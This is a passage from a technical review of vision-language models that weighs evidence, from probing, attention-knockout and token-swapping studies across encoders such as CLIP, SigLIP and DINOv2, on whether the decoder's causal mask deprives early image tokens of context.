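| Qwen2.5-3B | CLIP, frozen | deleted | down 2.9 to 16.7 points |

So avoiding a loss does not require the kept maps, the trained encoder, SigLIP or the extra data, at least with Vicuna. They might still help a decoder that does show a loss, but this is conjecture, because none of these studies trained Qwen2.5 with D-Attn's identity matrix, or D-Attn with a frozen encoder.

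Yuan and colleagues' full design, SAISA, provides a little more evidence on the choice of encoder. It also removes the feed-forward updates to image tokens, and compensates with a separate connector for each decoder layer. Compared with an ordinary model using the same encoder, SAISA gained 1.4 points on average with CLIP and 0.5 with SigLIP, so SigLIP did not make the removal any easier.

They also tried ConvNeXt, a convolutional encoder, which builds up context from neighbouring regions instead of letting all patches attend to each other. The average score rose by 1.2 points, but the score on GQA, which has many questions about how objects relate, fell from 61.1 to 57.7. The GQA score fell by only 1.1 with CLIP and rose by 0.4 with SigLIP. ConvNeXt's larger drop is what we would expect from the redundancy argument, since it mixes less information between patches, but a single benchmark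 is weak evidence.

The evidence that larger decoders need the attention less is weak. The loss shrinks sharply between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because a larger decoder does more of the comparing in its text tokens, but this is only two sizes with one score each, and the 3B run may have gone wrong. Liu and colleagues found no such pattern when they froze image tokens completely, removing both attention and feed-forward updates, and retrained decoders of about 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models kept 100.3%, 98.8% and 97.4% of their original performance, so if anything the loss grew with size.

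Even that growth is doubtful. One Chinese-language test, on which the smallest model's score rose from 28.6 to 34.9, raises that model's average a lot. Without that test, the three figures are about 97.6%, 98.9% and 97.6%. Size alone doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-3B did so badly.

*The choice of tests* explains more, at least for the 7B models. Six of Liu and colleagues' nine benchmarks are in the group Kim and colleagues call general, where Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.5 points. Only TextVQA mainly tests reading text, and the Vicuna model's score on it fell from 58.2 to 57.1. On harder visual tests, the results for Vicuna are mixed. SAISA scored 26.0 on MMVP, a vision-centric test that Kim and colleagues also use, while the ordinary model scored 24.7.

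The complete ViCA design, which freezes image tokens throughout and lets text attend to them in only a few layers, did worse. OCRBench fell from 31.4 to 28.7 and RealWorldQA from 55.8 to 51.2. On tests that ask the model to draw a box around a described object, it kept only 74.8% of the original performance. Some of this loss must come from the other things ViCA removes, so not all of it is evidence for patch-to-patch attention. Still, precise location is an obvious place to look for a loss that general benchmarks would miss. Even with this harsher removal, Vicuna lost 2.7 points on OCRBench, less than the 28.6 points Qwen2.5-3B lost.

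The decoder family is perhaps the most plausible remaining explanation. The large losses come from Qwen2.5, while Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 3 models lost little under similar removals. Wu, Lu and Liu's masking results fit this, since Qwen2-7B relied on patch-to-patch attention much deeper into the network than Vicuna did. But Kim and colleagues also used different captions for the first stage of training, so the decoder family was not the only difference. Training Vicuna and Qwen2.5 with the same captions, removal and tests would settle whether the family is responsible.

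Kuo et al. and Kim et al. can therefore both be right about the models they trained. Some decoders can learn to do without exchange between patches, with little loss in performance on ordinary questions. Others perform better with it, particularly on text and charts, and may gain a bit more when it runs in both directions.

### How much of the processing depends on other patches

Kim and colleagues' broader claim, that the decoder goes on processing the image, has good support even in Vicuna. When Liu and colleagues removed the attention updates to image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 without retraining it, the model kept 91.7% of its performance, close to Ma, Qiu and colleagues' figure. Removing the feed-forward updates left only 71.2%. After retraining, the figures were 100.2% and 99.2%, respectively.

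So the trained model does a lot of processing on image tokens, but most of the processing its answers rely on is applied to each token separately. The mask can affect this processing only by changing its inputs.

The useful attention is also concentrated in a few layers. When Liu and colleagues kept attention updates to image tokens only in layers 6 to 11 of the 32 (counting from zero), the model kept 98.3% of its performance without retraining. The image tokens went on changing noticeably through layer 17, but text tokens drew on them mainly in layers 0, 1, 7 to 11 and 14, so most of the later changes came too late to affect the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, then, the causal mask is most likely to matter in about six layers. Fan and colleagues found that most standard tasks do not need the decoder's attention and feed-forward updates to image tokens, but that a small set of vision-centric tasks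 benefits from them. They also found that these updates can do harm, for example by making the model's judgement of an object's colour depend too much on the background.

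## How much of the whole image one encoded patch carries

The redundancy argument is based on every encoder output depending on the whole image, but it holds only if each patch's vector contains the context that other patches would otherwise have to supply in the decoder. Dependence alone doesn't guarantee this. If a change in the sky shifts the vector for a patch of grass very slightly, that vector depends on the sky, but nobody could work out from it what the sky looks like.

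### Limited capacity and indirect training

A 336 × 336 image with three color channels contains 338,688 numbers, while CLIP's vector for one patch has 1,024. A linear map, such as the ones that compute queries, keys and values, can extract at most 1,024 independent quantities from that vector, so the encoder can keep only some of the image's information in it. Attention also loses detail, because a head that spreads its attention over hundreds of patches outputs something close to the mean of their value vectors.

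CLIP's training also doesn't specify what information each patch should keep. CLIP adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, and trains that token's final vector to match the caption. SigLIP pools its patch outputs into one vector and trains that instead. In both cases a patch affects the loss only through what it contributes to that single vector, so training doesn't reward a patch for duplicating information that can be collected from other patches. Fan and colleagues point out that this doesn't match how the decoder works, since it reads the patches one by one.

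They also found that about 40% of the image tokens entering the decoder carry no image-specific meaning. Their vectors are almost the same whatever the picture shows, and removing them did not lower performance. These patches, at least, do not carry the whole image.

### What a single patch reveals

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) tested single patches from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They picked one patch vector at random from each image and trained a linear classifier to predict the image's class from that vector alone. They did this separately for ordinary patches and for high-norm tokens, a small group of patches with unusually long vectors.

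| Task (accuracy, %) | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad categories) | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Places205 (types of scene) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| Pet breeds | 47.8 | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| Aircraft models | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

An ordinary patch is nearly always enough to tell whether a picture shows a ship or a horse, and often enough to tell what kind of scene it is, but rarely enough to tell which model of aircraft or car it shows. Some of the chosen patches lie on the object itself, so the figures probably overstate how much information a patch gets from the rest of the image. DINOv2 also trains its patch outputs directly, unlike CLIP, so the exact numbers may not apply to CLIP.

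High-norm tokens make up about 2% of the total and tend to sit on uniform background. They hold more information about the whole image and less about their own patch than ordinary tokens do. A linear classifier could identify an ordinary patch's position 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm patch's only 22.8%. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large encoders reuse patches with little useful content to store global information. When they gave the encoder a few spare tokens, called registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. This fits the capacity argument, since an encoder with room for a full summary in every patch would have little need to sacrifice some of them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the effect to a small set of neurons and moves it into extra tokens without retraining.

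Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, examined how global information enters the affected background patches. In a large DINOv2 model, these patches first directed up to 40% of their attention to the class token, and their vectors grew sharply in length only a few layers later. When Ma and colleagues stopped patches from attending to the class token, the average length of these vectors fell from 523 to 124, while that of ordinary background patches fell only from 54 to 49. Much of the global information in these patches therefore seems to come from the class token's shared summary of the image rather than from separate exchanges with hundreds of other patches.

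Researchers disagree about what high-norm tokens contribute in vision-language models. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found three to five of them per image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, each receiving about seven times as much of the decoder's attention as other image tokens. When the tokens were decoded into words, those words named the main object far more often than words decoded from ordinary tokens did. The high-norm tokens were enough on their own to answer broad questions about simple images, but removing them improved answers to questions about detail in complex ones. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that these tokens are placeholders. The tokens' average vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images, and LLaVA's average score was 52.8 without them and 52.7 with them.

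The two findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. Suppose each high-norm vector is the sum of a large part c that is the same in every image and a smaller part u that varies, with all these parts at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between two images is then

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖u‖²)

which is 0.99 when u is a tenth as long as c. A vector of length 100 would still have a varying part of length 10, enough to hold a coarse summary. And if removing the tokens costs nothing, the decoder may simply be able to get the same summary from other tokens.

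### Removing an object's own tokens

If every patch carried the whole image, deleting the tokens that cover an object would not stop the decoder from recognising it. Neo, Ong and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), using 4,318 images in which an object filled about 2 to 4% of the picture. They kept an image only if the model failed to identify the object after they covered the object's pixels with noise. This rules out most cases where the model could guess the object from the scene, such as a keyboard in front of a monitor.

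They then gave CLIP the unaltered image and replaced the object's tokens with an average vector at the decoder's input. If the model still recognised the object, information about it must have reached other tokens inside the encoder. The table shows the share of correct identifications that the model lost.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the image | "Is there a …?" | Open question |
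|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and one ring of neighbours (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and two rings (60) | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Random tokens (60) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| High-norm tokens (3.1) | 5.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The model still recognised most objects when only the object's own tokens were removed. Removing one ring of neighbouring tokens as well more than doubled the loss in recognition, so most of the remaining information was in those neighbours. Even with two rings removed, the model still recognised about a third of the objects when asked a yes/no question, which requires little information about the category, but it recognised few when asked an open question. The high-norm tokens contributed almost nothing, so the decoder does not rely on them to identify small objects.

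Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, repeated the test with a wider range of images and models, and counted a token as part of the object if its patch overlapped the object by even one pixel. Replacing these tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at listing the object from 58.1% to 19.4%, and InternVL3.5-8B's from 83.3% to 33.2%. These losses are larger than those Neo and colleagues found, possibly because the stricter definition leaves no part of the object in a neighbouring patch. Replacing two further rings of tokens around the object lowered accuracy to 10.6% for LLaVA and 20.7% for InternVL. Information about a small object's identity spreads beyond its own patches but weakens quickly with distance.

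### Blocking attention inside CLIP

Information also moves in the other direction, from the surroundings into a patch. A patch of brown fur could belong to an ear, a leg or a tail, and only the rest of the animal settles which. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, used this to test how much context CLIP puts into a patch and how much the decoder can add. They collected 2,840 body parts of animals and people in 567 images, and converted the decoder's vectors at each part's positions into a ranking of all the words in the vocabulary. If the correct word came *n*th out of V words, the patch scored

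1 − log n / log V

With Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000, a rank of 1 scores 1, a rank of 3 scores about 0.89, and a rank of 100 scores about 0.56. Each part got the score of its highest-scoring patch. The average for LLaVA-1.5-13B ranged from 0.82 for people to 0.92 for cows.

The researchers then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the image. When they blocked it only in the decoder, scores barely fell, so CLIP had already supplied most of the context. When they blocked it in both networks, scores fell sharply, although some parts, such as a person's leg, remained recognisable in isolation. Surprisingly, when they blocked it only in CLIP, the decoder made up most of that drop despite its causal mask.

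They also varied how many of CLIP's 24 layers the block covered. When it covered the last six, LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered completely, but the two models with 7-billion-parameter decoders did not. As the block grew to the last 12 and then the last 18 layers, the 13B model's recovery became less complete and started later in the decoder. Extending the block to all 24 layers made almost no further difference.

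In Takishita and colleagues' comparison, blocking the exchange between patches in only the last 18 of CLIP's layers lowers scores about as much as blocking it in every layer. The context that the decoder cannot rebuild therefore seems to come mainly from layers 7 to 18, though those layers may need the output of the first six. The comparison doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that the first six layers extract basic visual features that the decoder cannot replace.

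This is good evidence for the redundancy argument, at least for context from the same object. Each animal or person fills at least a fifth of the picture, so the test provides little evidence about small, distant things. It also measures word rankings, not answers. The averages combine parts from all over the image, so they cannot show whether the decoder helps patches near the top, which have few earlier patches to draw on, as much as those near the bottom. If the block did not cover CLIP's class token, a summary of the image could also have reached the part through it, and less of the result would be due to the decoder.

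### Swapping tokens between images

How much the vision encoder and the language decoder each contribute to representing spatial order depends on the model. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models three coloured squares in a row or column and asked questions such as what colour the square to the left of the green one was.

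Suppose one image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and a second image shows them in reverse. The researchers replaced the vectors for the red square in the first image, where it is on the left, with those from the second, where it is on the right. They did the same for the blue square. The swap left the order of the colours and each token's place in the decoder's sequence unchanged. It changed only the encoder's record of where the red and blue squares were.

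Swapping the squares' own tokens rarely changed the answer. But when the researchers also swapped the strip of background above and below each square, Qwen2-VL-7B switched from red to blue. The encoder's record of position therefore outweighed the token's actual place in the decoder's sequence, and much of that record was in the background. (A credit map that highlighted only the squares would miss it.)

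Linear probes showed the same strips. Cui and colleagues trained the probes to tell from a square's tokens whether the square was on the left, in the middle or on the right. The probes gave the background in the square's column the same label as the square.

The strips alone do not prove that patches have exchanged information. Gemma 3's SigLIP encoder adds a position vector to every patch before the first layer, and the strips are already there at that point. In Qwen2-VL, whose encoder handles position only inside attention, the strips form over the first five to ten layers.

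Another of their tests separates context from location. The researchers shifted the row so that one spot held the right-hand square in some images and the left-hand square in others. Location alone can't distinguish the two squares at that spot, so a probe relying on it could get at most five out of six squares right, or 83%. For Gemma 3, the probe scored 81% before any attention and 99% by layer 10. For Qwen2-VL, it rose from 23% to almost 100%. By then, a patch's vector reflects where its square stands relative to the others, information that could come only from other patches.

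Cui and colleagues tested what the decoder could do on its own by removing the encoder's information about the squares' order. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Main source of spatial order | Accuracy on squares | Accuracy with encoder order removed |
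|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | encoder | 100% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B | encoder, except for columns | 98% | 57% |
| Pixtral 12B | decoder, layers 8 to 17 | 55% | 41% |

Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3 lost a lot of accuracy but stayed well above chance, so their decoders can partly rebuild the order. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping the squares' own tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer, which suggests that the decoder had added its own order information to them. Columns are an exception for Gemma 3. Probes could read vertical position from its encoder's outputs, but swapping those outputs didn't change the answer.

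In Pixtral, swapping strips changed the answer only in decoder layers 8 to 17, and had no effect at the decoder's input or in its first seven layers. If the decoder has to work out the order by itself, the causal mask has more chance to affect the result. But the evidence for Pixtral is weaker, because the model did poorly on the task to begin with, and removing the encoder's order raised its accuracy from 55% to 78% on a version with different shapes.

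The encoder's record of order also matters in ordinary photographs. Cui and colleagues strengthened it in every image token, which corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's spatial mistakes and 40.2% of Gemma 3's. Random changes of the same kind corrected 13.1% and 9.6%. These figures use the best strength for each photograph. When the strength was fixed in advance using other examples, the method corrected 22% to 38% of mistakes, depending on the model and direction.

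### Rough position and exact extent

Knowing that a cup is left of a plate takes much less information than drawing a box around the cup. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two tasks in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 614 photographs of household objects. Replacing an object's tokens with an average vector cut the model's accuracy at drawing a box around that object from 84.5% to 19.6%. Accuracy on the object's relation to the other object, such as left of or behind, fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Also replacing one ring of neighbouring tokens reduced relation accuracy to 89.7%, while replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it by only 1.6 points.

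This suggests that information about an object's relative position spreads into the surrounding tokens, while information about its exact extent stays in the object's own tokens. But the block of identical average vectors that replaces the object may itself mark where the object was, and the decoder could use that location to answer. Relative position therefore probably spreads less than these scores imply, though Cui and colleagues' swaps, which leave no such block, also suggest that it spreads.

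In other models too, information about an object's exact extent seems to be local to the object's own tokens. In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' study, replacing those tokens cut bounding-box accuracy from 35.3% to 5.9% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 72.6% to 11.3% in InternVL3.5-8B. These losses were proportionally larger than the losses in naming the object.

Even a patch's own exact position can become harder to read inside the encoder. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict each token's row and column. The classifiers worked well in the early layers of both models' encoders but poorly by the last ones. In the decoder, position became readable again, most clearly around layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. The loss in the encoder is compatible with the results from the strips, because one of three positions in a row is much easier to encode than one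 cell in a large grid. The decoder also gets position information independently of the encoder, from its position encoding and the causal mask.

The first premise of the redundancy argument therefore holds for only some kinds of context. Information about the type of scene, the broad category of the main object and the rough arrangement of objects spreads widely across patches, so an early image token can hold it without attending to later ones. The identity of a small object reaches mainly the neighbouring patches. Its exact outline and fine details, such as the model of a car, stay largely in the patches that show them, apart from what a few high-norm tokens store. If the causal mask does any harm, the harm should appear where image tokens need such details from later patches.

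## What early patches lose under the causal mask

The causal mask should do the most harm at the top left patch, because inside the decoder that patch can't draw on any other part of the picture. In LLaViT, Kim and colleagues let image tokens attend to later ones to even out the attention among them, and judged the change by benchmark scores. Wu, Kim and Akata later made the same change, but they also measured the harm directly by testing at each layer how well a simple classifier could tell what each image token showed.

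### Six models and a probe for every layer

Wu and colleagues combined each of three encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP) with the Vicuna-7B decoder and trained each combination twice, once with the causal mask and once with the image-bidirectional mask. Each of the six models kept its mask through both of LLaVA-1.5's training stages. The first stage trained only the connector, on 558,000 captioned images, and the second trained the connector and decoder together on 665,000 instruction examples. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the two models with the same encoder received identical encoder outputs, and any difference between them must arise in the connector or the decoder.

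The test was semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel with a category such as wall, sky or bed. The main dataset, ADE20K, has 150 categories and covers indoor and outdoor scenes. Wu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe at the encoder's output, at the connector's output and at each decoder layer they tested. For an image token with vector x(i), the probe computes a score for every category c,

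score(c, i) = w(c) · x(i) + b(c)

and the highest score gives the label. One set of weights serves every position in the image. The researchers then interpolated the grid of scores up to the image's full resolution and compared the result with the correct labels.

Their main measure was mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one category, intersection over union is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

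where TP counts the pixels correctly given that label, FP the pixels wrongly given it, and FN the pixels that should have had it but didn't. If the sky covers 100 pixels and the probe labels 100 pixels as sky, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80 / (80 + 20 + 20), or 67%. The mIoU is the average over all categories, so lamps count as much as sky. Pixel accuracy, the second measure, is simply the share of pixels with the right label.

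### The drop at the connector and the recovery in the decoder

The encoder column in this table follows from the differences that Wu and colleagues report.

| Encoder | Mask | mIoU at encoder output | mIoU at connector output | mIoU at best decoder layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | causal | 34.38 | 33.22 | 40.74 |
| CLIP | image-bidirectional | 34.38 | 32.68 | 41.16 |
| DINOv2 | causal | 45.58 | 42.90 | 44.50 |
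| DINOv2 | image-bidirectional | 45.58 | 40.47 | 44.82 |
| SigLIP | causal | 38.70 | 31.44 | 35.39 |
| SigLIP | image-bidirectional | 38.70 | 32.39 | 41.26 |

In every model the score falls at the connector and rises again in the decoder. With the causal mask, the fall is only 1.2 points for CLIP but 7.3 for SigLIP. Most of the recovery comes in the early decoder layers, and for CLIP it goes well past the encoder's own score. (Vicuna's vectors are wider than CLIP's, which gives the probe more numbers to work with, so the comparison with the encoder slightly favours the decoder. The connector's output and the decoder layers have the same width.)

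The probe results don't quite establish Wu and colleagues' claim that the connector is a bottleneck that gives up fine spatial detail for a better match with language. CLIP's vector for a patch has 1,024 numbers and Vicuna's has 4,096, so the connector has room to keep all the detail and may just arrange it in a way that a linear classifier separates less well.

The decoder cannot retrieve from the encoder what the connector dropped. It can recover only information that is still in the connector's outputs, and the causal mask can affect that recovery only if some of the information comes from other patches' vectors.

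Wu and colleagues found the same fall and recovery in LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL, which use other decoders. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) also found that LLaVA-OneVision improves on the connector's output, though they tested the value vectors instead of the full vector at each position. Segmentation performance from the value vectors rose up to layers 14 and 15, then fell steeply. Even the best value vectors did worse on three of six tasks than the original SigLIP encoder, which had not been trained as part of a vision-language model.

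### Hiding the right and the wrong patches

Wu and colleagues used attention knockout to test whether the recovery depends on other patches. They took images in which the probe confused two categories, for example by labelling part of a ceiling as sky. In all decoder layers, they set the attention score from every image token to every token labelled with one chosen category to −∞. The tokens with that label could still attend to the rest of the image, but not to themselves or each other.

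When the researchers hid the patches labelled as sky, the model corrected its mistakes in fewer layers and ended with fewer errors. When they hid the patches correctly labelled as ceiling, the mistakes lasted longer, and segmentation was worse in the middle and late layers than in the untouched model. Wu and colleagues conclude that correctly labelled patches pull their mislabelled neighbours towards the right category.

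They repeated the test with the CLIP model on many images, for patches wrongly labelled as sky, ceiling or grass. In each image they counted the wrongly labelled patches at each decoder layer, as a share of the count at layer 0. If 40 patches are wrongly labelled as sky at layer 0 and 10 at layer 20, the share is 25%. In all three categories the share fell faster with the wrong label hidden and more slowly with the correct label hidden. Hiding the correct label sometimes raised the number of errors above its starting level.

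The second kind of knockout, which hides patches labelled with the correct category, is better evidence that patches exchange information. It blocks the mislabelled patches' attention only to other patches, whereas hiding patches with the wrong label also stops the mislabelled patches from attending to themselves, which could weaken the error without any help from neighbours. But the researchers did not test hiding an equal number of randomly chosen patches, so part of the damage could come from losing a large piece of the image rather than from losing the correct category in particular.

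These results seem to conflict with those of Takishita and colleagues, who blocked the decoder's attention around animal parts and found that the parts stayed nearly as recognisable. But they scored each part by its best patch, so a leg could keep its score even if half of its patches were misread. Wu and colleagues selected images for their misread patches, where context from neighbouring patches can help most. CLIP can give most patches the context they need and still leave a minority that the decoder has to correct.

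In a causal decoder, an anchor can help only the patches after it in raster order. Suppose the top row of an image shows a ceiling and the probe wrongly labels the first patch as sky. The correctly labelled ceiling patches to its right and below can't help that patch, however many there are.

### Accuracy by position

Wu and colleagues compared the two CLIP models position by position at the same intermediate decoder layer. The top left of a photograph is usually sky, wall or ceiling, which makes some positions easier to label than others. The images were the same for both models, so comparing them at each position controls for this.

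| Position in raster order | Pixel accuracy, causal | Pixel accuracy, image-bidirectional | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 0 | 61.95% | 76.30% | 14.35 |
| Patch 1 | 68.51% | 79.33% | 10.82 |
| Patch 2 | 70.69% | 79.31% | 8.62 |

The image-bidirectional mask removes more than a third of the causal mask's errors at patch 0. Its advantage shrinks over the first 50 patches, which cover the top two rows and the start of the third. Wu and colleagues call the problem context starvation and observed that accuracy in the top left corner did not improve with depth under the causal mask.

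Chance is an unlikely explanation. ADE20K has 2,000 validation images, so the sampling error on a gap like this is roughly 1.5 points at most. A second training run might have given somewhat different figures, but there is no reason for ordinary variation between runs to produce a gap that is largest in the top left corner and fades along the row, which is exactly the pattern expected from the mask.

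So the strong version of the redundancy argument is wrong for the first few positions. Both models receive the same 576 vectors from CLIP, so if the vector for patch 0 already contained all the context that helps to classify it, attending to later patches in the decoder would add nothing.

It is less certain how much information patch 0 lacks, because a single probe is used for all positions. Under the causal mask, patch 0 attends only to itself and the system prompt, while a typical patch attends to hundreds of others. Its vector could contain the right category in a slightly different form, which a probe trained almost entirely on other positions would misclassify. Training a separate probe for each position would show whether the information is missing or only encoded differently. The shared probe may still be the fairer test of what the decoder can use, since text tokens also attend to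 every position through the same key and value maps.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes may underestimate what the vectors contain. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), which used a task without images, nonlinear probes scored higher than linear ones but led to the same conclusions about how accuracy changes between layers. This offers some reassurance about the layer curves, but the study did not compare positions.

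The probe also measures only how well a patch's own content can be recovered, not whether patch 0 carries information about a person at the bottom right or about how two distant objects relate. The deficit for such context could be larger than 14 points and extend much further into the image.

### Why the mask hardly matters for the rest of the image

With CLIP, the best mIoU over the whole image rises only slightly, by 0.42 points from 40.74 to 41.16, and with DINOv2 it rises by 0.32. This is consistent with the large gap at the first patch, because the first patches are a small part of the image. The gains at patches 0, 1 and 2 add up to about 34 points, which is 0.06 points when averaged over all 576 patches. Even if the first 50 patches each gained ten points, a generous assumption, accuracy over the whole image would rise by only 0.9 points.

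These mIoU gains are also too small to attribute to the mask with any confidence. The connector comes before the decoder's attention, so the mask cannot act on its outputs directly. Yet the causal model in each pair already scores higher there, by 0.54 points for CLIP and 2.43 for DINOv2. The connectors were trained separately, each with its own mask later in the network, and ended up with different weights. Wu and colleagues report one model per configuration, so we don't know how much two runs with the same mask would differ.

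Peak scores are a better comparison than the amount of recovery. DINOv2 recovers 4.35 points with the image-bidirectional mask and 1.60 with the causal one, but nearly all of that difference is because it starts lower with the first mask.

Away from the first positions, the CLIP result supports the practical claim that the mask makes little difference to what a patch's vector shows about its own category. The decoder still improves on the encoder's output, adding 7.5 points to the causal CLIP model's score, and the knockouts suggest that at least some of this gain comes from attention between patches. Wu and colleagues argue that the mask matters little because a patch needs only a modest number of neighbours, and most patches already have enough among the earlier ones, which makes later patches nearly redundant.

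Unlike the redundancy argument, this explanation depends on earlier patches containing the same information as later ones, as when both show parts of the same wall. It fails when the clue appears only further down the image. For example, a strip of grey at the top could be a roof or a road, and the building below would show which. Averages over ordinary scenes would barely reflect such cases.

### The SigLIP gap

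With SigLIP, by contrast, mIoU under the causal mask peaks at 35.39 in layer 12 and then declines. Under the image-bidirectional mask, it keeps rising to 41.26 at layer 32, above the encoder's own 38.70.

The limited context of early patches can't explain a gap of 5.87 points. SigLIP's larger input gives 729 patches, so the first 50 are an even smaller share of the total than with CLIP. Either the mask affects SigLIP's image tokens across most of the picture, or the gap comes from some other difference between the two models.

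A failed training run could explain the late decline, but the causal SigLIP model answers questions reasonably well and scores higher than the causal CLIP model at reading text (50.2 versus 46.9 on TextVQA). Liu and colleagues also found a similar decline in LLaVA-OneVision, which combines SigLIP with a causal decoder. Their result makes the decline more believable but does not show that the mask causes it. They saw the same rise and fall in two models with other encoders, and they had no image-bidirectional versions to compare.

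Wu and colleagues do not explain the gap. They report accuracy by position only for CLIP. The same breakdown for SigLIP would show whether the gain is spread over the whole image, and repeating both runs with new random seeds would show whether it is real.

If it is real, much of it may still come in layers too late to affect the answer, since text tokens in the CLIP version of LLaVA-1.5 take information from the image mainly up to layer 14. If SigLIP models work the same way, the difference between the masks at layers 10 to 14 matters more for the answer than the difference between the two peaks.

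### The same models answering questions

Wu and colleagues also tested all six models on question-answering benchmarks. Scores vary between training runs of the same model, which SR (2025), in *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks*, measured by training the ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B five times with different seeds. To help judge the differences between the six models, the last column below multiplies the standard deviations from those runs by √2, which gives the typical size of a difference between two single runs.

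| Benchmark | CLIP, causal → image-bidirectional | SigLIP | DINOv2 | Typical difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.6 → 62.7 | 61.1 → 62.1 | 62.1 → 60.5 | 0.3 |
| MMBench | 66.4 → 65.5 | 63.7 → 66.9 | 57.7 → 55.3 | – |
| MME, perception | 1483 → 1538 | 1414 → 1402 | 1304 → 1247 | – |
| MME, cognition | 284 → 288 | 275 → 298 | 324 → 326 | – |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 35.3 → 36.2 | 34.7 → 34.9 | 34.6 → 32.4 | 0.3 |
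| POPE (is an object present?) | 86.8 → 86.9 | 84.4 → 84.8 | 87.2 → 85.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| ScienceQA | 68.7 → 69.7 | 70.4 → 70.7 | 66.1 → 66.3 | 0.4 |
| TextVQA | 46.9 → 47.0 | 50.2 → 53.6 | 14.0 → 13.7 | 0.4 |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 56.0 → 57.5 | 58.2 → 53.3 | 51.4 → 45.8 | 2.0 |

The CLIP models score nearly the same. Eight of the nine scores rise, but GQA, POPE and TextVQA each change by only 0.1 points, and the 1.5-point change on VizWiz is within normal variation. The gains on MMMU and ScienceQA are larger than would be expected from a different random seed alone, though it isn't obvious why giving a corner patch more information about the image would help on either benchmark.

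SigLIP's gain of 3.4 points on TextVQA is far outside the normal range, and its loss of 4.9 on VizWiz is more than twice the typical difference. Seven of DINOv2's scores fall, several by much more than a change of seed would explain. Wu and colleagues link this to DINOv2's training, which used no text, but that doesn't explain why letting image tokens attend to each other in both directions should make answers worse.

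The noise estimates are rough because SR had only five runs and used CLIP with the causal mask. Its scoring must also have differed, since its models averaged 58.3 on TextVQA and 44.8 on VizWiz, far from the causal CLIP scores here. In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 model varied three times as much on TextVQA as LLaVA-1.5. SigLIP's gain would stand out even with that much variation, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a claim about SigLIP in general.

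SigLIP improves on TextVQA but gets worse on VizWiz, which is odd because many VizWiz questions also involve reading labels and packages. Part of the reason may be that many VizWiz questions have no answer. *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that this is true of 27% of the training questions and 32% of the validation questions. LLaVA-1.5's standard prompt for this benchmark instructs the model to reply "Unanswerable" when the picture doesn't provide enough information. A small change in how often the model gives that reply could raise or lower its score by several points, even if its ability to interpret images stayed the same. Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately would test this.

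Across the six models, more accurate patch labels do not reliably come with better answers. DINOv2 has the highest mIoU of the three encoders under either mask, but its models score about 14 on TextVQA, while the others score around 50. With the image-bidirectional mask, DINOv2's peak mIoU rises slightly, but most of its answers get worse.

A probe can show that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Liu and colleagues measured how often information goes unused in LLaVA-OneVision by asking which of two pictures shares the art style of a third. On 33.3% of all the questions, a simple comparison of the image tokens' value vectors found the right picture but the model answered wrongly. The reverse happened on only 6.0%.

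Other patches also often contain the same information as the corner patch. The decoder can answer a question about the sky using any other image token that shows sky, so misreading the first one rarely matters. It could matter for a small sign or a bird that appears only in the top left corner, but benchmarks contain too few such questions for a loss to show up in average scores.

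## Whether answers change when image tokens are shuffled

Benchmark questions rarely depend on details in the top left corner, where the causal mask does most harm, but researchers can change which patches come first. They run the encoder and connector as usual, shuffle the resulting image tokens, and feed them to an unchanged decoder. The top left patch might now be the 400th token, able to attend to the 399 patches before it, while a patch from the bottom row might come first and have no earlier patches to attend to. Unchanged answers don't necessarily show that the order of image tokens, or the mask, is irrelevant.

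### Shuffling in LLaVA-1.5

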